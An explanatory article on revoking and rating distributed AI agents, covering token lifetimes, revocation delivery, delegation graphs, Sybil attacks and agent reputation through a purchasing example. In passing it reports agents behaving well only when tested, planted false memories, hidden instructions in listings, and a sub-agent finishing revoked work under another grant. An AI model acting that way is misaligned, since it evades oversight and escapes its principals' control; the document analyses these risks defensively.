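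Short token lifetimes are better understood as a way to deliver revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens that agents must keep refreshing, so that cancelling an agent takes effect when its next refresh fails. An agent performing 50 actions a second could still perform up to 15,000 before then. The issuer must also check at each refresh that the agent, its parent and Ana all still have their authority. Irreversible actions still need a separate safeguard, such as Ana's approval.

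Many tokens aren't short-lived. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, the protocol for passing tasks between agents, didn't enforce token expiry, and that some tokens stayed valid for hours. An attacker could use one to repeat a hotel booking. Under the IETF's July 2026 draft, *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, workloads would obtain new credentials at intervals "typically on the order of hours".

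### How a cancellation reaches the services

The most direct method is for a service to check a token with its issuer every time an agent presents it. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request has to wait for the issuer's answer. If Ana's errand makes its 4,000 calls within half a minute, the issuers must answer about 133 checks a second. A service can reduce the load by reusing each answer for ten seconds, but a token may then keep working for up to ten seconds after it is revoked.

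With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the identifiers of cancelled credentials and services download the list at intervals. The load depends on the length of the list and the number of services, not on how many actions the agents take. An hourly list is useless for a token that lasts 30 seconds. A list downloaded every ten seconds could help, and it would stay short because the issuer can drop each entry once the token expires.

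The issuer can also send the service a signal when something changes. API Evangelist, a guide to interface standards, gives the example of a token that lasts an hour and a user who is fired after forty minutes. Nothing in OAuth informs the service of the firing, so it would accept the token for another twenty minutes, long enough for 60,000 actions at Ana's hypothetical rate. The Shared Signals Framework, final since September 2025, fills this gap. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how cooperating organisations exchange security events as signed messages.

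The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2024) already included "human or robotic users" as a draft. *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) covers two events, a revoked session and a changed credential, but a product can comply without supporting every use case. Ana's company therefore can't assume that a supplier with a compliant product will act on both.

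Workload Identity Security Events (WISE), still a proposal in July, would extend these signals to running software. Lombardo, one of its authors, says it covers replaced credentials, withdrawn trust and changes in a workload's security condition, including for agents that act for people or other agents.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Delay before a service refuses the token | Load | If the issuer is unreachable |
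|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Rest of the token's life | Renewals only | Tokens expire on time, but honest agents can't renew |
| Check on every use | Until the next request | One query per action | The service must refuse everyone or risk accepting revoked tokens |
| Revocation list | Up to one download interval, plus publication | One download per service per interval | The service has only an old list |
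| Pushed signal | Delivery, plus time to apply it | One message per service per cancellation | No signal arrives, and the token works until it expires |

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) modelled ten revocation arrangements on a network of 1,000 gateways, programs that check agents' requests before passing them to tools. In the main scenario, a fifth of the gateways couldn't receive the operator's messages. Checking every request took 600 messages per gateway, and refusing requests when the check failed reduced availability for legitimate users by a fifth. Revocation lists used 750,000 bytes per gateway. Ordinary pushed signals reached only 80% of the gateways. Adding a second, independent route reached them all, using about eight messages and 4,000 bytes per gateway, and let through less than one unauthorised call per gateway. When half the gateways were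 cut off, that arrangement still admitted fewer than two such calls but exceeded the researchers' limit on messages. These results come from a model, so real products may perform differently.

For Ana's errand, it makes sense for suppliers to verify requests to read prices without contacting the issuer, but to check with the issuer before accepting an order. Those checks would add only a handful of queries.

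Pushed signals are also limited to suppliers that Ana's company has already connected with, so a new supplier would receive nothing. The issuer may also have no record of tokens that agents have narrowed locally, and South calls revocation across chains of such tokens "largely unsolved". A partial remedy would be to tell every connected supplier that Ana's original grant has been cancelled, and have them reject any token whose chain begins with it.

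### An acknowledged cancellation that did not take effect

P in the formula ends when the last service starts refusing the token, which may be long after the revocation appears complete to the issuer. Liu and colleagues tested this with Keycloak, an identity server, on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers had blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways, but both receivers still acknowledged and stored the revocation.

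Of 225 calls, 112 still succeeded, creating files and database rows that the revocation should have prevented. The same happened in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. The experiment sent 112 calls through the blocked half by design, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

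An AI agent then chose its own actions on ten file and database tasks, running each task twice. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the connection was blocked, it made 344 more, which caused 145 changes.

Keycloak doesn't automatically resend an acknowledged message, because it treats the message as delivered and no longer keeps it for collection. Liu and colleagues want a revocation to count as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and independent checks show no further effects within a set period. For Ana's company, a supplier's "message received" is therefore weak evidence that a revocation is complete. A useful confirmation would come from the system that accepts orders.

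### Cancelling a parent without stopping shared agents

If Ana cancels the purchasing agent's authority, its sub-agents should lose theirs too. A service could check every ancestor of a token before accepting it, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that the delay grows with the length of the chain. It's also not always right to cancel everything below the parent.

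Suppose the purchasing agent and a maintenance agent both delegate to a shared catalogue agent, which uses a translation agent at another company. When Ana withdraws her grant, the catalogue and translation agents should keep working under the maintenance agent's grant. If only the purchasing agent had authorised the catalogue agent, both should stop, including the translation agent at the other company.

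Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. They treat grants as arrows in a graph, and an agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Ana. Removing a grant e from the graph G has this effect:

```
agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

The set reach(G) contains every agent that such a path leads to. An agent loses authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn grant. A program can find which agents lose authority by searching the graph twice, once with the grant and once without.

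The effects of several withdrawals need to be calculated together. If the company withdraws both grants to the catalogue agent but checks each withdrawal separately, it finds a surviving path through the other grant each time and cancels nothing. In random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of 39,991 cases.

The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant:

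| Method | Matched VERA's rule | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything below the grant | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where another grant still supported it |
| Cancel only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect crossed a boundary |
| VERA | 100% | None |

VERA's score is true by definition, since the rule it applies is also the standard used for scoring. The other two rows are more informative, although the researchers designed the workflows, and the percentages would change with the amount of sharing. Of the 47 graphs they extracted from 28 outside applications, 31 had at least one step with several parents, so the problem isn't confined to their examples.

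VERA is fast enough. For 200 agents, roughly the size of Ana's errand, finding the affected agents took 0.17 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took 46 milliseconds. A service does this when it receives a revocation, so individual requests don't have to wait. But the proof depends on a signed list of every agent that currently has authority, and Ana's list would be out of date within seconds as sub-agents come and go. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, and its rule doesn't fit grants that need approval from, say, two of three managers.

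The catalogue agent keeps its authority, but that doesn't settle what happens to the work it was doing for Ana. Zhu and Wang warn that the agent could use the maintenance grant to finish her job. Their protocol lets work continue only if the system explicitly ties it to another grant that is sufficient without hers. It reports the shutdown as complete, incomplete or undetermined, and never counts a timeout as complete. The distributor would have to support such a protocol, and if an outside service can't confirm what it has stopped, the shutdown's status remains undetermined.

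### Tasks that outlive their authority

Cancelling too little is dangerous, but a legitimate task can also lose its credential before it is finished. Suppose the distributor accepts Ana's order on Wednesday and expects the seals to arrive the following Tuesday. Her mandate expires on Friday, so after that the purchasing agent can't ask about a late delivery or return the wrong parts. Extending the mandate would also let the agent keep buying. A separate credential that permits only checking, cancelling and returning existing orders would be safer. This fits South's advice that renewing access for long tasks shouldn't give an agent more than it needs.

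If Ana leaves the company on Thursday, her signature on the mandate remains mathematically valid, and a supplier that checks only the signature and the date will accept another order. The company should make each renewal depend both on whether the agent is still running and on whether Ana still has purchasing rights. It also needs to tell services that already hold valid tokens that her authority has ended. South describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider instruct a service to end a particular user's access.

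Ending an agent's current access may not be enough, because its registration and trust relationships can remain and an attacker can use them later. South distinguishes ending access from *de-provisioning*, which removes the agent's identity and permissions everywhere. An extension to SCIM, the standard that companies use to create and delete employees' accounts across applications, would treat an agent as an entry with an owner. Deleting the entry should trigger the agent's removal from connected systems. Sub-agent 137 has little to delete, but the purchasing agent may have accounts with dozens of suppliers.

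But deleting the purchasing agent as soon as Ana leaves could leave the order for seals unattended. South recommends planning for transfers of ownership so that an agent's management doesn't depend on one employee. Ana's manager could take over the existing order and decide whether to sign a new mandate for the rest of the budget. Until then, the agent should be able to track deliveries but not buy anything.

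*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact can invalidate a queued message. If the distributor has only queued the order when Ana's authority ends, it should check her authority again before accepting the order. If it accepted the order on Wednesday, the expiry on Friday shouldn't cancel a sale that both companies have agreed to. Ana's instruction to buy the parts "by Friday" could mean that the agent must order them by then or have them delivered by then, so the mandate should specify which.

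## Reputation when new identities cost nothing

Suppose the distributor receives an order from sub-agent 137 and confirms that the certificate is genuine, that Ana's grant covers pump seals, and that nobody has revoked it. The agent is asking for thirty days' credit, so the distributor also wants to know whether this buyer usually pays.

A *reputation* is a judgement about how somebody will behave, based on reports of their past behaviour. If Ana's company paid 98 of its last 100 invoices on time, the distributor can predict that it will probably pay the next one on time. Reputation also deters bad conduct, because a company that wants credit next year has a reason to pay this month. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, separate these two functions and study only deterrence.

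A record can help others predict conduct without deterring misconduct. A program that can't anticipate punishment may have a long and informative record, but others can't use it to deter the program. A company that plans to close next month may have an excellent record and no reason to protect it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists a deliberate version of this among its threats, in which somebody builds a good reputation in order to exploit it, possibly more than once.

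Reputation depends on authentication, since a distributor must recognise a returning customer before it can look up that customer's record. But authentication doesn't show that the customer is honest, because a fraudster can authenticate too. Certification tests something against a standard, as when an issuer signs an agent's score on a planning test, so an agent can be certified before it has done any business. A reputation needs a history, and it comes from whoever dealt with the agent, including people who are mistaken or lying.

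### A score that rewards starting again

The Beta reputation formula turns a record into a number between 0 and 1:

```
score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)
```

The result estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good, assuming every success rate was equally likely before any outcomes were observed. The extra numbers act as one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one, so a single success doesn't produce a perfect score.

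An agent with 40 good and 60 bad outcomes scores 41/102, or 0.40. A newcomer scores 1/2, or 0.50. The agent can therefore improve its score by making a new key pair and abandoning the old one, which takes a fraction of a second. This is called *whitewashing*, and under this formula it raises the score of any agent with more bad outcomes than good.

The service can discourage agents from switching identities by giving newcomers a lower starting score. If it counts four imaginary bad outcomes instead of one, a newcomer scores 0.20 and the agent with the mixed record scores 0.39, so that agent has no reason to switch. An agent with 5 good and 60 bad outcomes scores 0.09 and would still switch. The service can keep lowering the starting score until almost no agent gains from a new name, but every honest newcomer then starts with a worse score than most known cheats.

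More elaborate formulas don't avoid this problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, 2026) point out that classical systems such as EigenTrust, which combines participants' ratings of one another into a global score, assume fairly stable identities. They add that a single overall score can mislead even when an agent's identity is stable, because the agent may behave well in one kind of work and badly in another.

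### The price of free names

Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no convention for deterring cheats does significantly better than making newcomers suffer, including any that trusts newcomers.

In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gains one point. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gains two, and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone sees the complete and accurate history of every identifier, but players can take new identifiers for free, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer.

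Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, and the average payoff comes close to the maximum of one point per round. When names are free, a cheater can return under a new one. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, which would work if nobody made mistakes. Friedman and Resnick assume that a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, and that the population is large enough for this to happen in almost every round, so the threat would end all cooperation.

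The arrangement that survives is one they call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Cheating a cooperative partner gains one point, so starting again must cost at least one point on average. The best average that any stable convention can reach is:

```
average points per round = 1 − α / (2 − α)
```

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the average is about 0.95, so free names reduce the value of cooperation by about 5%. Established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. If players stay for five rounds, the loss rises to 11% because there are more newcomers to mistreat.

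In practice, dues are usually milder than this. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once. The distributor could similarly demand payment in advance from unfamiliar agents. Either way, honest newcomers are put at a disadvantage even though they have done nothing wrong.

The proof applies when α is below 0.3, meaning that players stay for more than about three rounds on average. A sub-agent that places one order and exits is outside that range, and has no later rounds in which anyone could reward or punish it.

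An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats would exclude poorer honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person at most one per community, using a signature that lets it approve the identifier without seeing it. Players can then stay anonymous and still cooperate fully, since anyone without such an identifier looks suspicious. The intermediary must be able to tell people apart. For agents, it would have to count principals, not agents, because Ana's company can start as many agents as it likes.

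### What Douceur proved about Sybil attacks

Friedman and Resnick also assume that the public history is true. Free names undermine this assumption too, because a seller of bad seals can invent 500 satisfied customers. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence or fake a good record.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considered how a participant in a network could establish that two unfamiliar parties really are different, with no trusted authority to help. The only direct method is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

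- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, an attacker can reuse one computer to create any number of identities.
- If the network accepts anyone for whom, say, five members vouch, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can add as many more as they like.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can collect several identities by visiting one group of members after another.

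The first limit is a serious problem for agents, because an attacker can rent a thousand computers for the few seconds a test takes. Douceur concludes that the conditions for stopping Sybil attacks are unrealistic in a large network without a central authority. The result concerns whether identities belong to different parties, so it doesn't show that every reputation system must fail. A trusted authority that gives each party exactly one identity avoids the problem.

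One person can have legitimate reasons to use many identities. Ana's 200 sub-agents need separate identifiers so that an investigator can tell which one ordered the seals. They would become a Sybil attack if they all recommended the same supplier and somebody counted their recommendations as 200 independent opinions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. The report treats this as some evidence of fabricated identities, but people openly running many agents could produce the same ratio.

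### What a Sybil-proof score can promise

Even if nobody can detect fake identities, a scoring rule might make them useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied this for a fixed network in which links record how participants have treated one another. They proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric, as the computer scientist Traupman explains, if relabelling the participants leaves the reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of links matters. (A rule that gives everyone the same score would resist manipulation, but it would also be useless.)

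Symmetric rules fail because an attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network, with a counterpart for every participant and link. The copy has the same structure as the original, so a symmetric rule gives the most trusted participant's counterpart the same score as the real participant.

Cheng and Friedman also proved that some asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof. These rules measure reputation from one participant's position, so two observers can give the same agent different scores. One approach uses maximum flow, which measures how much trust can reach an agent from the observer through chains of participants, with each link limited by how much one participant trusts the next. Suppose the distributor trusts a haulier up to 1,000 euros, based on past business, and the haulier trusts a workshop up to 300. If that is the only route, the workshop's score with the distributor is 300. The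 workshop can invent 500 partners who praise it and one another, but its score stays at 300 because none of them increases the haulier's trust in it.

This guarantee doesn't limit the combined score of an attacker's identities. *MeritRank* (2022) notes that under maximum flow an attacker can create many identities that each receive the same score. If the workshop sets up fifty fakes behind its own pipe, each can score 300, and a distributor that gave each of them 300 euros of credit would risk 15,000 euros. Giving each of Ana's sub-agents the full budget is the same mistake. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for a similar reason, since a rule can meet the older standard and still leave profitable attacks open.

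An observer-based score also needs an observer with a history. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a score from payments alone. Its data cover 66 million payments over 157 days through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments between programs. To rate an unfamiliar seller, a buyer starts from the sellers it already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. A fake customer counts only if it has paid one of the buyer's existing sellers, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

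In a test on 813 buyers, the best-performing version of the ratings put the seller a buyer chose next in first place for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating that version cost an attacker 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a simpler rule that counts shared customers.

Those results are encouraging, but I would not rely on them, because a rating that predicts where a buyer will spend next doesn't necessarily predict whether the service will be good.

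The method also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. The average buyer in the data spent only about $37 over the whole period, and a fifth of that wouldn't deter someone planning a larger fraud. Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues the digital currency that most of these payments use.

### ERC-8004, a public ledger of agent reputations

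The largest public experiment with agent reputation so far took almost none of these precautions. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register or rate an agent for a small transaction fee. The ledger's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by opening another blockchain account, or wallet, and rating the agent from there.

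Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on each chain until 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
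| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row is the closest the study comes to counting live agents. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the researchers checked only that a valid registration file declared a service. Some of the services may not respond, so even 3%, 4% and 15% could be too high.

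The ratings have no common scale. The ledger accepts almost any number and lets reviewers choose their own labels, so some ratings run from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and several hundred record an agent's revenue. The ledger's own summary is a plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating moves the average to any target t if its value is:

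```
value = (n + 1) × t − n × m
```

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one extra top rating to reach an average of 90. On Base, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027, while the typical agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70.

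The Beta formula wouldn't have protected the ledger either. Raising the score of the agent with 40 good and 60 bad outcomes from 0.40 to 0.90 takes 508 fake good outcomes, which would cost about $1.37 on Base.

Few ratings show any sign that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% came with neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so it is unclear what the reviewers were rating. Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found no correlation between their scores on the two chains. Scores on BNB Smart Chain were bunched near the top, which makes a correlation harder to find, but the result does not support the idea that the ratings predict conduct.

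### How the study identified Sybils

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its original funder by finding the account that first put money into it, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers with the same original funder as one suspected campaign, even across different chains. They then deleted all the flagged ratings and recalculated every agent's score. Agents "without valid feedback" are those that had no ratings left after the deletion.

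A shared funder is a clue to coordinated reviews, but relying on it can flag independent reviewers and miss coordinated ones. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. The study doesn't describe removing exchange wallets, so it may have flagged some independent reviewers. A company that funds its employees' wallets would also look like a campaign. An attacker can avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The main flag also leaves out wallets first funded by smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain.

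The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. Two groups of wallets are very unlikely to have been independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet rated ten agents 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

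Coordination doesn't prove an intention to deceive, though, since a monitoring service that tests thousands of agents automatically might produce similar records. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were deleted, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, which is odd if the purpose was to promote those agents. The study doesn't measure whether anyone lost money because of a false score. It makes a very good case that most ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base aren't independent opinions, but a weaker one that most of the reviewers are attackers.

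### Repairing the ledger

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. The ledger should separate reserved names from working agents, and give each label a fixed unit and range. It should replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. Ratings should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Influence should cost more when more money depends on the score, for instance by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses. The ledger should also limit influence per principal instead of per wallet.

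The first two are worth doing regardless of Sybil attacks, because nobody can interpret an average that mixes revenues with star ratings. The median helps only agents with many honest ratings. Ethereum agents had two ratings on average, so three fake ones would be enough to determine the median.

Requiring proof of payment gives limited protection against fake ratings. The proofs in the study were unverified claims, and on Base 92.6% of ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Verification would expose invented payments, but a seller could still pay itself through a fake customer and, as Ramji and colleagues point out, lose only the transaction fee.

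Most of these repairs therefore depend on the last one. A limit per reviewer does little if one person can pose as 80 reviewers, and a limit per principal requires a way to identify the principal. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping wallets by their funder or by an attested identity. Grouping by funder would work until attackers began to use separate funders. An attested identity would be harder to fake, but somebody has to issue it and check that one company hasn't registered as fifty different companies.

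## Whether a short-lived agent can have a reputation, and what could carry one instead

Even if the distributor could rule out fake identities, it would find no record for sub-agent 137, which started twelve seconds ago. The agent will exit in another eighteen seconds, too soon to build a history. Such agents must either do without reputation or rely on the record of something that lasts longer than they do.

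### The case against agent reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that AI agents have to do without, even those that run for months. They start from the idea that reputation is a feedback loop. Others observe how somebody behaves and turn their observations into a rating. The rating brings in more work or less, and the prospect of losing work gives the person a reason to behave well. They say the loop needs eight conditions, and that agents built on language models meet none of them:

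| Condition | Why reputation needs it | What goes wrong with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Old ratings must apply to the same party | The name stays while the operator swaps the model, prompt or tools |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct must predict future conduct | A new prompt or model changes behaviour |
| Repeated dealings | Future business gives a reason to behave | A different agent may turn up next time |
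| Memory | Both sides must retain what happened | The model doesn't learn in use, and operators can wipe its notes |
| Observability | Others must see representative conduct | An agent may behave well only when tested |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Exclusion must hurt | The agent has nothing to suffer |
| Costly identity | Cheats must not start afresh for free | A copy takes seconds to start |
| Social learning | Others must learn from a punishment | Each agent works in its own separate context |

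Hu and colleagues trace these failures to how agents are built. An agent's parts can be replaced one at a time, its character depends on text, its memory sits outside the model, and copying it takes almost no effort. They cite findings that assigning a model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic, and that one attack planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate.

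They conclude that a reputation score for an agent is worse than none. A high score encourages people to hand over bigger tasks, although the agent behind the name may have changed. An attacker can also build a record from thousands of tiny transactions within hours and then exploit it in a single large transaction. They want constraints set beforehand instead. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, software would monitor its actions as they happen, and the system would automatically stop an agent that deviated. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a simpler reason to set limits in advance: an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done the damage.

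Parts of Hu and colleagues' argument are too strong. They say that cooperation collapses when names are free, but in Friedman and Resnick's model it continues, with newcomers at a modest disadvantage. Hu and colleagues also say that no Sybil-proof score can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman ruled out only symmetric scores.

More importantly, several of the eight conditions matter for deterrence but not for prediction, so an agent's record could help predict its behaviour even if punishment would not deter it. Hu and colleagues reply that an agent's behaviour shifts too much for its record to be a reliable guide. Whether it does depends on how firmly the agent's configuration is fixed. Hu and colleagues' proposal would reset an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changed, which makes sense only if an unchanged configuration can have a reputation.

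### Punishing the owner instead

Hu and colleagues answer several objections. They say companies have reputations, despite having no bodies, because shareholders lose money and executives can go to prison. Reviews work for goods sold online because the goods don't change without notice and their makers are liable for defects. Safer models would help with only one of the four features, since good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, which an operator can replace. Models that keep learning might remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also drift more. People change too, but nobody can copy a person or reset one to an earlier state.

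The strongest objection is that the owner can be sanctioned instead. If Ana's company loses its credit whenever its agents cheat, the agents don't need to feel anything. Hu and colleagues accept this for services with an identifiable operator, but expect it to fail as delegation chains grow. At first, the person at the top of the chain takes the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be nobody to blame, as with abandoned agents that keep running or agents that pay for their own computing.

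Long chains seem to make the blame less fair but still useful. Ana's company chose to start 200 sub-agents, benefits from their work and can limit what they spend. If it has to pay for their mistakes, it has a reason to set lower limits and test its software. Hu and colleagues are right about agents with no principal, because a lost reputation would harm nobody. A supplier can still sell to such an agent if the agent pays in advance.

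Constraints also can't do everything that reputation does. A 400-euro limit caps what the distributor can lose on an order, but it doesn't help the distributor predict whether anyone will pay the invoice in thirty days.

### Five possible carriers

A record that outlives sub-agent 137 could belong to any of the following:

| Carrier | Who pays for bad conduct | How somebody could game it | Whom it shuts out |
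|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through lost credit or damages | Found a new company or buy one with a good record | New firms and people who need anonymity |
| Model and configuration | Nobody directly, though its maker may lose customers | Change it once it has earned a good record | New and custom-built agents |
| Parent agent | Whoever stands behind the parent | Have it vouch for accomplices | Agents without an established parent |
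| Platform | The platform, if services block it | Hide among its honest customers | People who run their own agents |
| Deposit | Whoever put up the money | Trigger payouts dishonestly | Anyone without spare money |

For the distributor's question about credit, the reputation naturally belongs to the principal, Ana's company. Each order adds to the company's payment history, however briefly the sub-agent ran. The company could escape a bad history by re-forming under another name, but that takes days and leaves an entry in a register. The new company would also have to pay in advance for a while, as new companies already do.

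But the company's good payment history doesn't show whether its new purchasing software confuses part numbers. The track record of the software's configuration is better evidence, especially if hundreds of other companies use the same configuration.

A platform usually has more to lose than any one of its customers, but its record is too coarse to be much use by itself. After a million clean sessions, one fraudulent customer barely changes the average. If suppliers block the whole platform because of the fraud, they also turn Ana away. The platform could keep a separate record for each customer and share it with suppliers, but it would then be vouching for principals. People who run their own agents, like the operator of MJ Rathbun, would have no platform to vouch for them.

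### Pooling the outcomes of many copies

Suppose a configuration fails with probability p each time it acts. The chance of n clean outcomes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the distributor needs enough clean outcomes that a 1% failure rate would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time:

```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so n = 299
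```

If all n outcomes are clean, the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one is a failure, the distributor needs 473 outcomes in total to reach the same conclusion.

An instance that acts only five times can't supply 299 outcomes, and five clean outcomes rule out only failure rates above 45%. Pooling the outcomes of 60 such instances gives 300. Ana's 200 sub-agents, acting five times each, would supply 1,000, which would put the failure rate below about 0.3% if all were clean. Pooling therefore lets short-lived agents build a useful record quickly, provided that they behave alike and their outcomes are independent.

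Instances behave alike only if they have the same model, instructions and tools. Hu and colleagues point out that providers update models without notice. A distributor would have to restart its count after each update, and if it isn't told about one, it would keep adding new outcomes to the old record. It also has to decide which other changes should restart the count. If every change to an agent's memory creates a new configuration, no configuration will ever reach 299 outcomes, but if memory is ignored, an agent with planted false memories inherits a clean record.

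Independence is harder to achieve. A standard rough correction for outcomes that come in groups is:

```
effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

N is the total number of outcomes, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how closely outcomes in the same group resemble one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If each instance's five outcomes have a ρ of 0.5, the 300 outcomes count as about 100 independent ones, which put the failure rate below 3%. If all 300 come from a single morning with the same model version and the same web pages, they form one large group. Even with a ρ of 0.1, they then count as about ten, which rule out only failure rates above roughly a quarter.

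Agents from different companies may also fail together. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which most agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that too little diversity among agents makes failures more correlated and can cause them to cascade. A record pooled across all users of one model may be very large and still not reveal a flaw that affects them all at once.

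The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, but an attacker will deliberately create tasks that don't. Three hundred problem-free orders from honest suppliers are little evidence of what the agents will do when a listing contains a hidden instruction.

Even a true failure rate of 1% may be too high for a large group. If each of the 200 sub-agents performs one task and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 87%, so Ana's company still needs the shared budget.

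### When a parent agent vouches

The distributor could also rely on the purchasing agent's word about sub-agent 137. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this might work along a chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, B monitors C and signs a report on its work, including a quality score and the resources C used. A checks whether B is good at monitoring, perhaps by looking for an independent body's certification of B's methods, and doesn't monitor C directly.

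This arrangement suits sub-agents because the parent knows which ones it started and what it asked them to do. But the purchasing agent lasts only until Friday, so its own reputation must also rest on something else, such as the reputation of Ana's company. Signing takes the parent no effort, so its promise means little unless the parent's side loses something when a sub-agent misbehaves. A hijacked purchasing agent could also vouch for 200 hijacked sub-agents as easily as for 200 honest ones.

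The distributor can contain that risk by setting one limit for the parent and everything it vouches for. *AgentValve* (2026) builds a payment system on a similar principle. Honest agents decide how much capacity to extend to one part of a network, and an attacker can't increase the total by inventing more identities in that part. If the distributor extends 1,000 euros of credit to the purchasing agent, that agent's sub-agents should share the same 1,000 euros whether there are two or 200. New agents that nobody will vouch for get no credit under such a rule, even if they are honest.

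### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

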